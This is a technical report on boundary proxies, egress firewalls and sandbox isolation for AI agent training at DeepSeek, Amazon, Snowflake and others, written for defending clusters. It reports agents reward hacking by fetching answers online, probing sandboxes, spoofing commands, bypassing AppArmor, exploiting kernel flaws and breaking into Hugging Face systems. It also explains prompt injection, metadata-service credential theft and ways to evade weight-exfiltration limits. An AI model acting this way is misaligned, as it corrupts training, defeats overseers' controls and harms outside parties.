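# Secure Proxies Between AI Training Clusters and Outside Tools

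## What a boundary proxy does and why training needs one

A boundary proxy is a separate service that requests must pass through when they travel between an AI agent's working environment and anything outside it. An AI agent here is a language model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files, fetching pages and using other tools, choosing each next step from the results. Developers train and test agents on large numbers of tasks on computing clusters, and many of these tasks need something the cluster does not hold, such as a software package or a web page. The proxy checks each request against a list of access rules, attaches any key the outside service requires, and records what passed.

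Companies have filtered their employees' web traffic through proxies for decades. In AI training, the user behind the proxy is instead an agent that writes and runs its own code, often with administrator rights on its machine. Each training update pushes the model toward whatever earned a high score, including methods that the task's author never meant to allow.

### The training loop

The training method is reinforcement learning, which improves a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the platform where the Chinese lab DeepSeek runs its agents' commands, divides this process into three stages. First, the current model works on a task, reading files and running commands. A program then scores the outcome from evidence such as exit codes or the share of tests that pass, and this score is the reward. Finally,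 an algorithm uses the recorded attempts and their rewards to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. One complete attempt, from the first prompt to the score, is called a rollout. Testing works in much the same way but leaves the weights unchanged.

Several programs share the work. A model server runs the model on graphics processors (GPUs) to generate text. The harness passes messages and tool calls between the model and its environment. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine. The trainer runs on the GPU cluster, where it scores the rollouts and updates the weights.

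*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how these pieces fit together in coding tasks at Amazon. Each task consists of a bug report, a software repository from before the fix, and a set of tests. A worker process acquires a sandbox, then alternates between asking the model for an action and running that action. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts its changes as a patch, applies the patch in a second sandbox and runs the tests there, away from anything the agent left behind in the first. The learning algorithm receives the result as a reward. Most of the runs split 16 GPUs evenly between learning and generating text. A run used about 26,000 sandboxes on average, too many for a person to watch.

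Amazon's runs turn rewards into weight changes with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO ("policy" is the field's word for the model). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another. In the standard form, an attempt *i* with reward *rᵢ* receives the advantage

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

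A positive advantage makes the text the model produced in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The formula does not depend on how the model got its reward. Suppose one attempt out of 16 copies the answer from a website and scores 1, while the other 15 are honest but fail and score 0. The copying attempt receives an advantage of √15, about 3.9, and each honest attempt receives about −0.26.

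### What the tasks need from the network

The simplest protection would be to disconnect the sandboxes, and developers do this where they can, but some tasks need outside access. Preparing a software task often means copying a repository and installing packages that other people publish. A machine-learning task may begin by downloading a pre-trained model, and a research task may consist mostly of searching the web. In a 2026 technical report, OpenAI said its sandboxes came with a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. Some workloads ran without internet or tool access, while others needed limited browsing or package installation.

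Developers can install known packages in advance, but an agent that builds something new may reasonably pick a library nobody foresaw. Cutting off network access can also change scores. Yan and colleagues ran 500 reference patches, the known correct solutions to a public set of coding tasks, under different conditions. Only eleven, about 2%, received a different verdict when the sandbox had no outbound traffic, but for those the same code could earn a different reward because of a network setting.

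### One package install, from the model to the registry and back

Suppose an agent, partway through a rollout, finds that a test needs the numerical library NumPy and decides to install it. The model generates a string of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) containing a call to run pip, the Python package installer. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system built by General Reasoning in which the model server extracts the tool call from this text and keeps the exact tokens and their probabilities, which the trainer needs later. The harness never handles tokens; it receives an ordinary message and passes the command to the sandbox.

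When a shell inside the sandbox runs pip to install numpy, pip requests the page `/simple/numpy/` from the package index, just as it would on a laptop. PyPI's *Index API* documents this address scheme for the main public registry of Python packages. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Simple repository API* specifies the reply, a page with one link for each of the project's files. Each link should include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The files may be on any host. An install therefore takes at least two requests, one for the list and one for the file, and it will fail if the allowlist (the list of destinations the operator allows) includes only the index.

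The boundary proxy receives each of these requests, checks it against the access rules and either refuses it or forwards it to the registry. Some clusters use a package proxy, an internal service that fetches and stores packages so that sandboxes don't have to contact public registries. It can serve NumPy from its own store if someone has requested it before.

The reply comes back by the same route. The installer picks a version, downloads the file, checks it against the hash and unpacks it. The check catches a file that was damaged or swapped along the way, but not a malicious package whose author published a matching hash. If the package arrives as source code, installing it can also run code written by its author. The installer then prints a few lines of output, the harness returns them as a tool result, and the model server adds them to the conversation, where text from outside the cluster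 can now influence the model's next action.

| Component | Information it has | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model server | The conversation as tokens, with the probability of each token the model produced | The model's output and the tool calls read from it |
| Harness | Messages, tool calls and their results | Commands before they run, and results before they reach the model |
| Sandbox | The command, the files, and any key stored there | Almost anything inside itself, including the installer and its requests |
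| Boundary proxy | The destination and, if it can decrypt the traffic, the full request | Whether a request passes, what it contains, which key it carries |
| Public registry | The package requested and the proxy's address | The list of files, the hashes and the files |

The sandbox is the one component in this chain that the agent controls. In General Reasoning's system, agents have a root shell, so they can rewrite the compilers, the system libraries and even the program that runs their commands. Zarov and colleagues therefore trust nothing inside the sandbox and keep the network rules in the proxy and the cluster's own network configuration. Settings and checks inside the sandbox can still be useful, but the agent can undo them.

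### Three jobs

Boundary proxies do three jobs, in combinations that vary from one system to another.

A boundary proxy can hold credentials so that the sandbox doesn't have to. Outside services recognize their customers by a secret key or token, and any code in a sandbox can read a key stored there. The blogger simedw, in *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, describes how the software company V7 avoids this. The sandbox contains only a meaningless placeholder, and the proxy puts the real key into each outgoing request, so the agent can use the service without being able to copy the key. This technique is known as credential injection.

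Another is to mediate requests, which means reading each one, deciding whether it may pass, changing it if necessary and recording it. For the NumPy install, a mediating proxy could permit downloads from the registry and refuse uploads to it. The record has some value of its own, since an agent with full control of its sandbox can delete the logs there but not the proxy's.

The remaining job is to control egress, the network traffic that leaves a sandbox or cluster, by making the proxy the only way out. Most programs will use a proxy if an environment variable specifies one, but simedw points out that this is only a convention, and a few lines of code can bypass the proxy by opening a connection directly. At V7, a firewall outside the sandbox accepts new connections only to the proxy's address and port and drops the rest. This policy is called default deny because the network blocks everything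 the operator has not expressly allowed.

A design that does one job well may still fail at the others. If a proxy hides the keys but leaves a second route to the internet, the agent cannot steal the keys, yet it can still send files anywhere. If a proxy limits which sites the agent can reach but does not read its requests, the agent can use any permitted site for any purpose.

### Firewalls see addresses, proxies see requests

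An ordinary network firewall filters traffic by the sender's and receiver's IP addresses, the port and the protocol. It can permit connections to a model provider's servers, but, as simedw notes, it cannot distinguish one operation on those servers from another, or a request made with the company's key from one made with somebody else's.

This limitation is serious for training because useful and harmful material often share an address. A code-hosting site may hold both a library that a task requires and a repository where the task's bug is already fixed. A firewall cannot distinguish the two downloads. They differ in the path, the part of the request that names the repository. On an encrypted connection, a proxy can read the path only by decrypting the traffic, inspecting it and encrypting it again, a process called TLS interception.

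Rules based only on numerical addresses also fall short. As Podala Narasimha (2026) observes in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a design paper on agents that manage computer clusters, operators identify outside services by name, and the addresses behind those names change. Rules based on names can fail too, because a permitted name may resolve to an internal address, such as the one from which cloud machines obtain their temporary credentials. V7's proxy looks up each name itself, rejects private and internal addresses, and connects only to the address it checked.

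The proxy depends on the firewall to force traffic through it. Even with both, data can leave through any destination the rules permit.

### The harms at stake

Stolen keys are the most familiar danger. A key in a sandbox is exposed to the agent, every package the agent installs, and anyone who can influence either. The damage may outlast the rollout, since a copied key works from anywhere until its owner revokes it.

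Fetched answers cause a problem specific to training and testing called reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score by a route the task's author did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most cases to simple shortcuts, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Zarov and colleagues audited 66 sessions on a set of coding tasks after General Reasoning had removed the fixes from the version history. In 24 of the sessions, the agents fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub, a code-hosting site. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, against 0.05 for the others, and earned about 87% of all the reward in the sample. The agents chose whether to fetch, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much fetching raised scores, but training uses the rewards regardless of how the agents earned them.

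Agents can also get answers through a package registry. Huang and colleagues report that agents at DeepSeek installed newer releases of packages to look for the functionality they were supposed to write. An agent with access to a registry may therefore take more from it than its dependencies.

Agents may also act on other people's systems. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI escaped through the internal package service and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Such break-ins harm people who never agreed to take part in the test, and a developer cannot undo that harm by discarding the rollout.

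Attacks can also come from outside the cluster, through text the model fetches. A language model reads instructions and data in the same stream of text, so someone who controls a web page, a log line or a tool's description can plant commands in it. This technique is called prompt injection. Podala Narasimha argues that designers should assume such an attack succeeds and ask what the agent could then reach. The paper reports no measurements, so it provides no evidence of how much its recommended controls would help, but the argument is sound because a filter that usually recognizes planted instructions may still miss the next one. The paper also discusses a rule of thumb popularized by the programmer Simon Willison, that serious harm usually requires untrusted input, access to something sensitive and a way to communicate outward, all in the same session. A proxy can block or limit the outward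 communication.

The last harm is theft of data or weights. Sandboxes may contain private code, and the systems around them hold reference answers and hidden tests. The weights are the most valuable files on the cluster, because whoever copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. They are on the GPU side, so protecting them depends partly on what a sandbox can reach inside the cluster, which rules about the public internet do not control. After the July incident, OpenAI announced more isolated sandboxes and further controls on access to weights.

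### The reference monitor

Computer security had a standard for such mechanisms long before AI agents existed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was a report to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its panel was mainly concerned with a legitimate user who could write and run arbitrary programs on the machine. An agent in a sandbox is in almost the same position as that user.

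The study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required any mechanism that implements the idea to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough that reviewers can be sure their analysis and tests are complete.

GCOS III, an operating system of the time, met none of the three requirements. Its hardware acted as a kind of reference monitor by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, a program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor itself did not qualify as the monitor because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify. The system was not tamper-proof either, since several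 teams had already broken in.

Each requirement carries over to a boundary proxy. A firewall rule that covers IPv4 but not IPv6 lets traffic bypass the proxy. A proxy whose rules are stored in a file inside the sandbox is open to tampering. Keeping the proxy small is the hardest requirement to meet, since a proxy that decrypts traffic, or a package server that handles many formats, contains a lot of code. Testing cannot fully make up for this. Anderson pointed out that when hired attackers fail to break in, the owner still doesn't know whether the system is secure.

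### The confused deputy

The other classical idea comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given its compiler, a program that translates users' code, permission to write in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing records were lost.

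A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, with no way to specify which it was using. The user could not have overwritten the billing file directly. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a token for writing to the billing file, which the user did not have.

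A proxy that holds keys is a deputy by design, because it uses its own authority to carry out requests from others. If it attaches a company-wide key to any request for a code-hosting site, an agent that should only read one repository can write to others, and every request will carry a valid key. A package proxy that has internet access and fetches any address it receives is also a deputy, because it uses its own access on the requester's behalf. The agent can be a deputy too, when planted text leads it to use its own credentials for whoever planted the text.

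This danger remains even if the check always runs, as Anderson requires. The operating system at Tymshare checked the compiler's request and allowed it because the compiler had the right to write there. To avoid the same mistake, a proxy must determine on whose behalf each request is made and what that party may do. V7 gives every run a short-lived token that identifies the customer and the run's rights, and the proxy verifies the token before it applies the rules. The agent can read this token, so the token's safety depends on how little it permits and how soon it expires.

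## Separating GPU servers from sandboxes: DeepSeek's DSec

DeepSeek Elastic Compute, or DSec, has run the sandboxes for all of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning and evaluation from its V3.2 model to V4.1. Its designers put the trusted GPU servers, which run the training and evaluation code, in a separate zone from the sandboxes, which run whatever the model writes and may have access to external networks. According to Huang and colleagues, the network permits only one path between the two zones, through a service called the API server.

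Because of this separation, an agent that takes control of its sandbox should have no direct route to the trainer or the model's weights. DSec separately controls what a sandbox can fetch from the internet, using a filter for each sandbox.

One unit of the platform has about 160 machines and serves about 3 million sandboxes a day, with up to 380,000 at once. That averages roughly 35 new sandboxes a second, but a single job can request 32,000 together, and peaks exceed 5,000 a second. Any check that DeepSeek places in the path has to keep up with those bursts. The company runs several such units, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model trained this way, describes demand for millions of concurrent sandboxes during V4.1 training. Dividing the machines into units also isolates experiments, so a task that exhausts its unit's memory does not disrupt unrelated work.

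### The route of a command

Training code requests a sandbox through a Python library, specifying the software image, processor and memory limits, lifetime and network rules. An identity service checks that the caller may make the request, and a placement service picks a lightly loaded machine. The API server then forwards the request to the edge, a service that runs on each machine. If the machine has room, the edge prepares storage, installs the network filter and starts the sandbox.

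To run a test suite in that sandbox, for example, the training code sends the command to the API server, which uses the sandbox's identifier to determine which edge is responsible for it. The API server therefore keeps no records about individual sandboxes, so any copy of it can forward any command, and operators can add copies as the load grows. The edge passes the command over a local channel to aether, a proxy that runs in each sandbox, and aether passes it to chronus, which manages shell sessions. The output returns by the same route. Short jobs that keep no state, such as compiling a file, skip aether and chronus and run directly in a container prepared in advance.

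The API server and the edge are outside the sandbox, but aether and chronus are inside it, where the agent may have administrator rights. DeepSeek needs them there to run commands and move files, but it cannot rely on them to restrain the agent. Containers on one machine share an operating-system kernel, so DeepSeek runs them inside virtual machines. An agent that breaks out of its container still has to escape the virtual machine to reach the physical host.

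The zones also share storage. The machines that host sandboxes load software images from 3FS, a distributed filesystem that DeepSeek already used for training. Sandboxes write to local disks, and the shared images are read-only, which reduces the exposure. Although the API server is the only permitted network path between the GPU servers and the sandboxes, a full security review would also have to cover the storage.

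### Identity and delegation

The identity service groups resources into projects, each with a quota and a list of who may do what. Projects can contain subprojects to any depth. A person, a harness or an agent with the right permissions can create a subproject, assign it part of the quota and grant others permissions within it. Nobody can grant a permission they do not hold, and a subproject cannot exceed its parent's limits.

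For example, a harness with a quota of 1,000 sandboxes might give an agent a subproject with a quota of 50 and permission to create sandboxes but not to change limits. The agent could divide its 50 among helpers, but it could not give them more than 50 in total or let them change limits. This bounded delegation addresses part of the confused deputy problem, because no party can pass on more authority than it has. It covers only management operations, such as creating and deleting sandboxes, and does not restrict what a running sandbox downloads.

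DeepSeek also uses agents to build environments that other agents later work in. The two groups have separate accounts, and the platform removes leftover files from the writable layer before it saves an environment. Otherwise, a builder's reference answer could end up in the sandbox of the agent that is supposed to work it out.

### Network rules for each task

The training framework sets network permissions for each task. In Huang and colleagues' example, the request for a sandbox allows access to PyPI, the Python package registry, but denies access to NPM, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Developers can specify these permissions by internet domain or by mirror, a local copy of a public registry.

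DSec enforces the rules with eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs safely inside the operating system's kernel. *ClawLess* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents with eBPF, explains that these programs can filter network packets and that operators can change the rules without rebuilding the kernel. In DSec, each sandbox has its own filter, which checks the address, port and protocol of the sandbox's traffic against an allowlist and rejects everything else. In the printed example, a sandbox could install a Python package but not a JavaScript one.

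The framework can change the rules during a task. For instance, a coding task might need a registry while the environment is being prepared, but no network once the agent starts work. If the rules were fixed, the developer would have to leave the registry open throughout or start a new sandbox for each stage.

Filtering on each machine avoids sending all traffic through a central firewall, which could become a bottleneck at this scale. It can also cover sandboxes outside DeepSeek's data center, which a firewall at the data center's edge would miss. When its own machines are more than 80% busy, DSec sends some new sandboxes to rented cloud machines that use the same container software.

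Like any firewall that filters only by address, the filter can allow or block access to a Python mirror but not to individual packages on it. Preventing an agent from downloading a release that contains the answer requires a mirror with restricted contents or a proxy that inspects each request.

The edge installs the filter from outside the sandbox, so administrator rights inside the sandbox should not be enough to remove it. But this protection depends on the kernel, and agents at DeepSeek have exploited kernel flaws.

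### When an outage changes the reward

Blocking too much can damage training as much as blocking too little. Huang and colleagues warn that if a package mirror or gateway goes down, agents can fail tasks even when they act correctly, which corrupts the rewards.

Under group relative policy optimization, a package mirror outage can mislead training. Suppose a model attempts a task 16 times. In eight attempts it installs a well-tested library, and in the other eight it writes the same function by hand. All 16 would have passed, but the mirror fails, so the eight installations fail too. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each attempt that used the library receives an advantage of −1 and each of the others receives +1. The next update makes the model less likely to install libraries, although there was nothing wrong with doing so.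 If the outage had affected all 16 attempts, they would all have scored zero, and the group would have provided no useful comparison.

In an evaluation, the same outage would simply make the model look worse than it is.

DeepSeek treats a crash differently when the agent causes it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that such an attempt counts as a failure and that DSec sends the training framework an additional signal about the crash. A low reward makes sense here because the agent's actions broke the environment. The framework therefore has to distinguish crashes caused by the agent from those caused by the infrastructure.

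DeepSeek runs several copies of each mirror and gateway behind one shared network address to make outages rare. The network switches spread requests among the copies. If a copy stops responding to the switches, they withdraw its route and send its traffic to the others within seconds. This protects against the loss of one copy but not against a mistake present in all of them, such as an allowlist that omits a server the package installer needs.

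### Moving the agent loop off the GPU servers

DeepSeek used to run the agent loop (the harness's cycle of requesting and running actions) on its GPU servers, in the same job as the model and the trainer. However, DeepSeek's scheduler can interrupt any GPU task at any time to make room for more urgent work (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). An interruption destroyed the loop but left the sandbox running, with all the files the agent had changed.

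To recover, the training framework had to match its saved state to the sandbox's state, which it did using a log of past commands. When it replayed an attempt, it took the results of completed commands from the log, because running them again could have repeated their effects. For example, a command that adds a line to a file would have added the line twice.

With V4.1, DeepSeek moved the loop onto DSec and split it in two. An agent sandbox holds the harness and its tools, and a separate worker container manages that sandbox and communicates with the trainer. Both keep their state if the GPU job stops, so the job can reconnect later and continue. In the meantime, DSec can pause idle sandboxes and reclaim their memory, and it resumes a paused sandbox automatically when the next request arrives.

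Huang and colleagues present the change as a way to survive interruptions, but it also affects security. DeepSeek trained V4.1 with several harnesses, including other developers' products such as Claude Code and OpenCode. That code no longer has to run beside the model on a trusted server. But the harness now shares a sandbox with the agent's tools, so DeepSeek has to consider whether an agent could alter it. The worker container provides some separation, because the part that reports to the trainer is outside the agent's sandbox.

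### How agents looked for answers

Agents at DeepSeek searched for answers in their sandboxes and on the network. In the sandboxes, they looked through the platform's files and communication channels. Some read logs that might contain traces of a solution. Others tried to send chronus commands that appeared to come from the legitimate user, or to replace a system program that chronus relied on.

DeepSeek responded with AppArmor, a Linux facility that restricts which files and communication channels a program may use, even when the program has administrator rights. An agent searching for an answer then tried to bypass the new restrictions through a low-level filesystem function. The attempt damaged the filesystem's records and forced the filesystem to shut down.

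Agents scanned the network for mirrors they could reach and searched package registries for existing code. A test of only the finished program could not reveal this, because copied code can pass as easily as original code.

Other failures were accidents. One agent searched every file on the system for some text and, by reading a special file, triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another agent, in a security exercise, also crashed the kernel by running attack commands in its own container instead of on the separate target machine. A third started a command that prints text forever, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of the output. Network rules would not have prevented these failures, because none of them required internet access.

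Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their access controls address only part of the problem and are not a general defense against destructive behavior. They also do not measure how well the controls work. Their experiments test image loading, environment assembly, memory use and processor scheduling, and their evaluation expressly excludes the integration with the training framework, which includes the network rules. The paper is good evidence that agents try these things in production, but readers cannot estimate from it how often the filters stop them or how many answers still get through.

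*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that DeepSeek restricted internet access, deleted the projects' version histories and cleared stored packages for its coding evaluations. DeepSeek's staff still saw agents looking for exploits. In one case, during a cybersecurity benchmark, agents took apart core Ubuntu Linux packages to find vulnerabilities.

### A separate limit for the weights

DSec's network filters apply to the sandboxes, so they would not stop an intruder or a dishonest employee who already had access to a GPU server. *DeepSeek-V4* also lists file transfer among the operations sandboxes support, and a compromised program on the GPU side could in principle use it to move data to a sandbox with external access. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret therefore needs to limit what leaves the GPU zone by any route, including the API server. DeepSeek has less at stake than some competitors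 because it publishes the weights of its main models.

The weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, which makes them harder to steal than a password that fits in a single packet. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposed using this advantage by capping the total data that can leave the servers running a model. Customers could still receive their text, but an attacker might be unable to extract the weights even after taking complete control of those servers.

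Anthropic announced a related measure in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes preliminary egress bandwidth controls, which restrict the flow of data out of the environments where model weights are stored. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits low enough that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised much of its network. It also found that to impose limits, it had to learn what data was leaving its systems and why. In the full report behind the announcement, Anthropic called the control experimental and described it as a step toward air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, if those become necessary.

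Anthropic's announcement gives no rates, but the time to copy a file is its size divided by the transfer rate. For example, one terabyte (10¹² bytes) at one megabyte (10⁶ bytes) per second takes 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a realistic comparison, with 552 billion parameters in its main network. Its file size depends on the number of bits per parameter.

| Weights | Size | Time at 1 MB/s | Time at 100 MB/s |
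|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure | 1 TB | 11.6 days | 2.8 hours |
| 552 billion parameters, 16 bits each | 1.10 TB | 12.8 days | 3.1 hours |
| 552 billion parameters, 8 bits each | 0.55 TB | 6.4 days | 1.5 hours |
| 552 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 0.28 TB | 3.2 days | 46 minutes |

The estimate of 11.6 days assumes the limit covers all outgoing traffic combined. If it applied to each server separately, a thief with 100 servers could send a different piece from each and finish in under three hours. The estimate also assumes the thief needs the full terabyte. DeepSeek already stores a large share of the V4 models' weights at 4 bits each when it generates text, so a much smaller copy may be good enough. Finally, the limit only delays the theft unless somebody notices and responds in time, since a steady megabyte per second adds up to about 31.5 terabytes a year.

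If a company sells access to its model, the limit must leave room for the text it sends to customers, which makes the limit harder to set. Text is compact, at roughly four bytes per token, so one megabyte per second carries about 250,000 tokens each second. In the discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a reply to a reader says it is reasonably likely that a laboratory's normal outflow is comparable in size to the weights of its best model, and calls this a core assumption of the method. If the outflow were far larger, a thief could hide the weights within it.

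The reader had calculated that if an attacker could hide 128 bytes in each customer session, a 0.64-terabyte model would take about 550 months to leak at 10 million sessions a month, but only five and a half months at a billion. A bandwidth limit would not catch this, because the amount of traffic would look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the text itself. Its method estimates how likely the claimed model is to have honestly produced each token, and uses this to calculate the maximum amount of hidden information the responses could carry. It does not cover a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behavior.

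A network limit also does little to stop people who control the hardware. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post about Anthropic's safety policy, argues that a company's weights are at most as secure as the cloud providers that host them, so Anthropic is probably vulnerable to corporate espionage by its own providers. Any developer that rents its computers depends on its providers' security in the same way.

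Anthropic has kept the bandwidth controls since then. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed them first among ten notable protections for its weights and said they make stealing multi-terabyte files slower and easier to detect. It also said its defenses did not extend to nation-state attackers with novel techniques, or to insiders who can obtain access to systems that process the weights. A security blogger's reading of the next edition, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found the controls still on the list and the same kinds of attackers still out of scope. Caveats on six of the ten protections were blacked out in the public version, which did not identify the six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bandwidth controls have known gaps.

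Anthropic's view of full isolation has shifted during 2026. In May, it wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to find out how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. It had also built a prototype that checks whether the text leaving its production systems comes from a specific set of weights.

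## Blocking the network and testing the block: Amazon's Sandman and Arctic-SWE

DeepSeek's rules let each task reach the mirrors it needs. Many coding tasks need nothing from outside once their environment is ready, so a developer can block the network completely for them. Amazon does this in Sandman, the sandbox service behind the coding runs described earlier. A complete block is easier to specify than an allowlist, but Amazon's engineers still found mistakes in their block when they tested it on live sandboxes.

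Sandman created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs between October 3 and 17, 2026. It runs on Kubernetes, software that starts and manages containers across many machines, called nodes. Each sandbox is a pod, a group of one or more containers that share a network address. Other Amazon workloads use the same cluster.

### How Sandman closes a sandbox

A small server called execd runs inside each sandbox. It receives commands over the network and runs them as root, the Linux administrator account. The worker that runs the agent loop is outside the sandbox and connects directly to the sandbox's address. The median delay is only 2 milliseconds for a command that does nothing, but the direct connection requires an open port on every sandbox. Sandman therefore has to control traffic both into and out of each sandbox.

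The outbound guard is a set of packet-filter rules inside the pod's own network. Sandman installs it with an init container, a helper that Kubernetes runs to completion before it starts the pod's main container. The agent's container lacks the helper's Linux privilege to administer the network, so even an agent with root cannot change the rules. The rules block all traffic except traffic within the sandbox and replies to connections that came from outside. Execd needs those replies to return a command's output.

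The inbound guard accepts connections to execd's port only from the trainer's pods and from the node. Every request except health checks must also include a secret token, which is different for each sandbox. An agent with root may be able to read its own sandbox's token, but that token doesn't work in any other sandbox.

Yan and colleagues describe the outbound guard as failing closed, meaning a missing or broken safeguard blocks the traffic or stops the run. If a helper cannot install its rules, Kubernetes does not start the main container, so the developer gets no sandbox rather than an open one.

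### What each boundary leaves open

Yan and colleagues list what each of Sandman's boundaries protects and what it does not:

| Boundary | Protection | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | An ordinary container without special privileges; guarded sandboxes cannot build raw network packets | Shared kernel; agent runs as root; no filter on system calls, no separate user identities, no read-only system files |
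| Outbound traffic | Rules in the pod block all but internal traffic and replies, and fail closed | Any sandbox without the outbound guard |
| Inbound traffic | Token for each sandbox; connections only from the node and the trainer's pods | Past access, because there are no request logs |
| Cloud metadata service | The outbound guard blocks it | Any sandbox without the outbound guard |

Execution is the weakest of these boundaries. A sandbox shares its node's kernel with containers from other workloads, so a kernel flaw could let an agent escape. Sandman does not map root inside the container to an ordinary user outside it, so an escaped agent could have root access to the node and remove the guards from every sandbox there. One of Amazon's machine types has enough memory for 21 sandboxes of the usual size.

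DeepSeek adds a virtual machine around its containers, but Amazon would have difficulty doing the same because giving each sandbox a small virtual machine requires either bare-metal servers or nested virtualization (running one virtual machine inside another). gVisor, a program that handles a container's system calls so that the container has less contact with the real kernel, only partly supports the packet filter that the outbound guard uses. Yan and colleagues do not claim that Sandman can withstand a malicious neighbor on the same machine.

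The table describes the current version, but most of the 3.1 million sandboxes had less protection. The first two of the four training campaigns, with about 293,000 sandboxes, ran without the outbound guard, and none of the four had the token or the inbound guard.

### Two faults found by testing

Amazon's engineers added the inbound protections after a live check showed that they could run commands in sandboxes from an unrelated pod, even when the outbound guard was working. Earlier versions blocked outgoing traffic from some sandboxes, but execd accepted commands from any program that could connect to it. Anyone with the same access to a grading sandbox could have altered its files and changed the reward.

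This fault also weakened the outbound block. Because the guard permits replies, a pod with internet access could have connected to a closed sandbox and carried data out of it. In the first two campaigns, which had neither guard, an agent could in principle have used its own sandbox to interfere with another. Amazon observed no such abuse, but it did not audit for it, and without request logs it has little evidence to examine.

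The token and the inbound guard fixed the fault. Podala Narasimha recommends default deny in both directions from the start, which would have closed the port to unrelated pods.

Another check found a fault in the outbound block. Sandman used a Kubernetes label to mark sandbox pods that should have no outbound access, but all 6 pods in the check carried the label and still reached the internet. Only a patched version of the provider, the component that creates sandboxes, installed the blocking rules, and an unpatched version had created these pods. The 2,540 labeled pods already on the cluster did have the rules, so inspecting them would not have revealed the problem.

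The provider now refuses to apply the label unless it also installs the rules. Failing closed could not have prevented this fault, because the provider had never tried to install the rules, so no installation had failed. Catching a missing safeguard requires a separate test for its effect. Sandman now runs a probe in each grading sandbox to check whether outbound access matches the job's declared setting. The probe also checks the memory limit, time zone and other conditions.

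METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, avoids relying on pod labels in its evaluation platform, Hawk. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes one rule that covers every pod in the parts of the cluster reserved for sandboxes. A pod without explicit permission has no outbound access and cannot even look up domain names. A forgotten setting therefore breaks the task, which somebody is likely to notice.

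### Proxy settings do not contain an agent

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training coding agents at the data company Snowflake. It runs on a single machine with eight GPUs, and up to 252 sandboxes use the machine's spare processors and memory. The sandboxes add almost nothing to the rental bill, whereas separate machines for them would have cost about $1,700 for a 70-hour run. But Snowflake gives up the separation that DeepSeek maintains between sandboxes and GPU servers, so an agent that escaped its container would already be on the machine with the trainer and the weights.

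The network rules block direct outbound traffic from the sandboxes, leaving only a tunnel back to the trainer and a package proxy that requires authentication. Liu and colleagues describe proxy settings as a way to provide connectivity, not containment. The agent can read and delete these settings, so they rely on the network layer to enforce the block, as simedw does.

The distinction is easy to miss in operation because most programs follow the settings and use the proxy even when the network rules are missing, so the proxy's logs look normal. The difference appears only when a program ignores the settings and connects directly.

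### The cloud metadata service

Cloud providers give each rented machine a metadata service, a web service at a fixed address that is reachable only from that machine. Programs use it to look up details such as the machine's name and region, and to get temporary credentials. For example, if an operator gives the machine permission to read certain stored files, any program on the machine can request a short-lived key that carries this permission, so nobody has to store a long-lived key on the disk.

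The service uses a request's origin to determine whether to trust it. Requests from a container leave through the machine's network, so the service may treat an agent as the operator's own software. The service then becomes a confused deputy, using the operator's authority on the agent's behalf. Depending on the machine's permissions, the agent could access private data, software images or other machines.

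Amazon's cloud can limit how many network hops the service's reply may travel. A limit of one normally stops the reply before it reaches a container, but Sandman's cluster allows two. Yan and colleagues found that unguarded pods could obtain the session tokens that programs use to query the service. They chose not to try to fetch credentials, so they did not establish what an agent could have done with them. The outbound guard blocks Sandman's coding sandboxes from reaching the service, but the hop limit is still two and workloads without the guard remain exposed.

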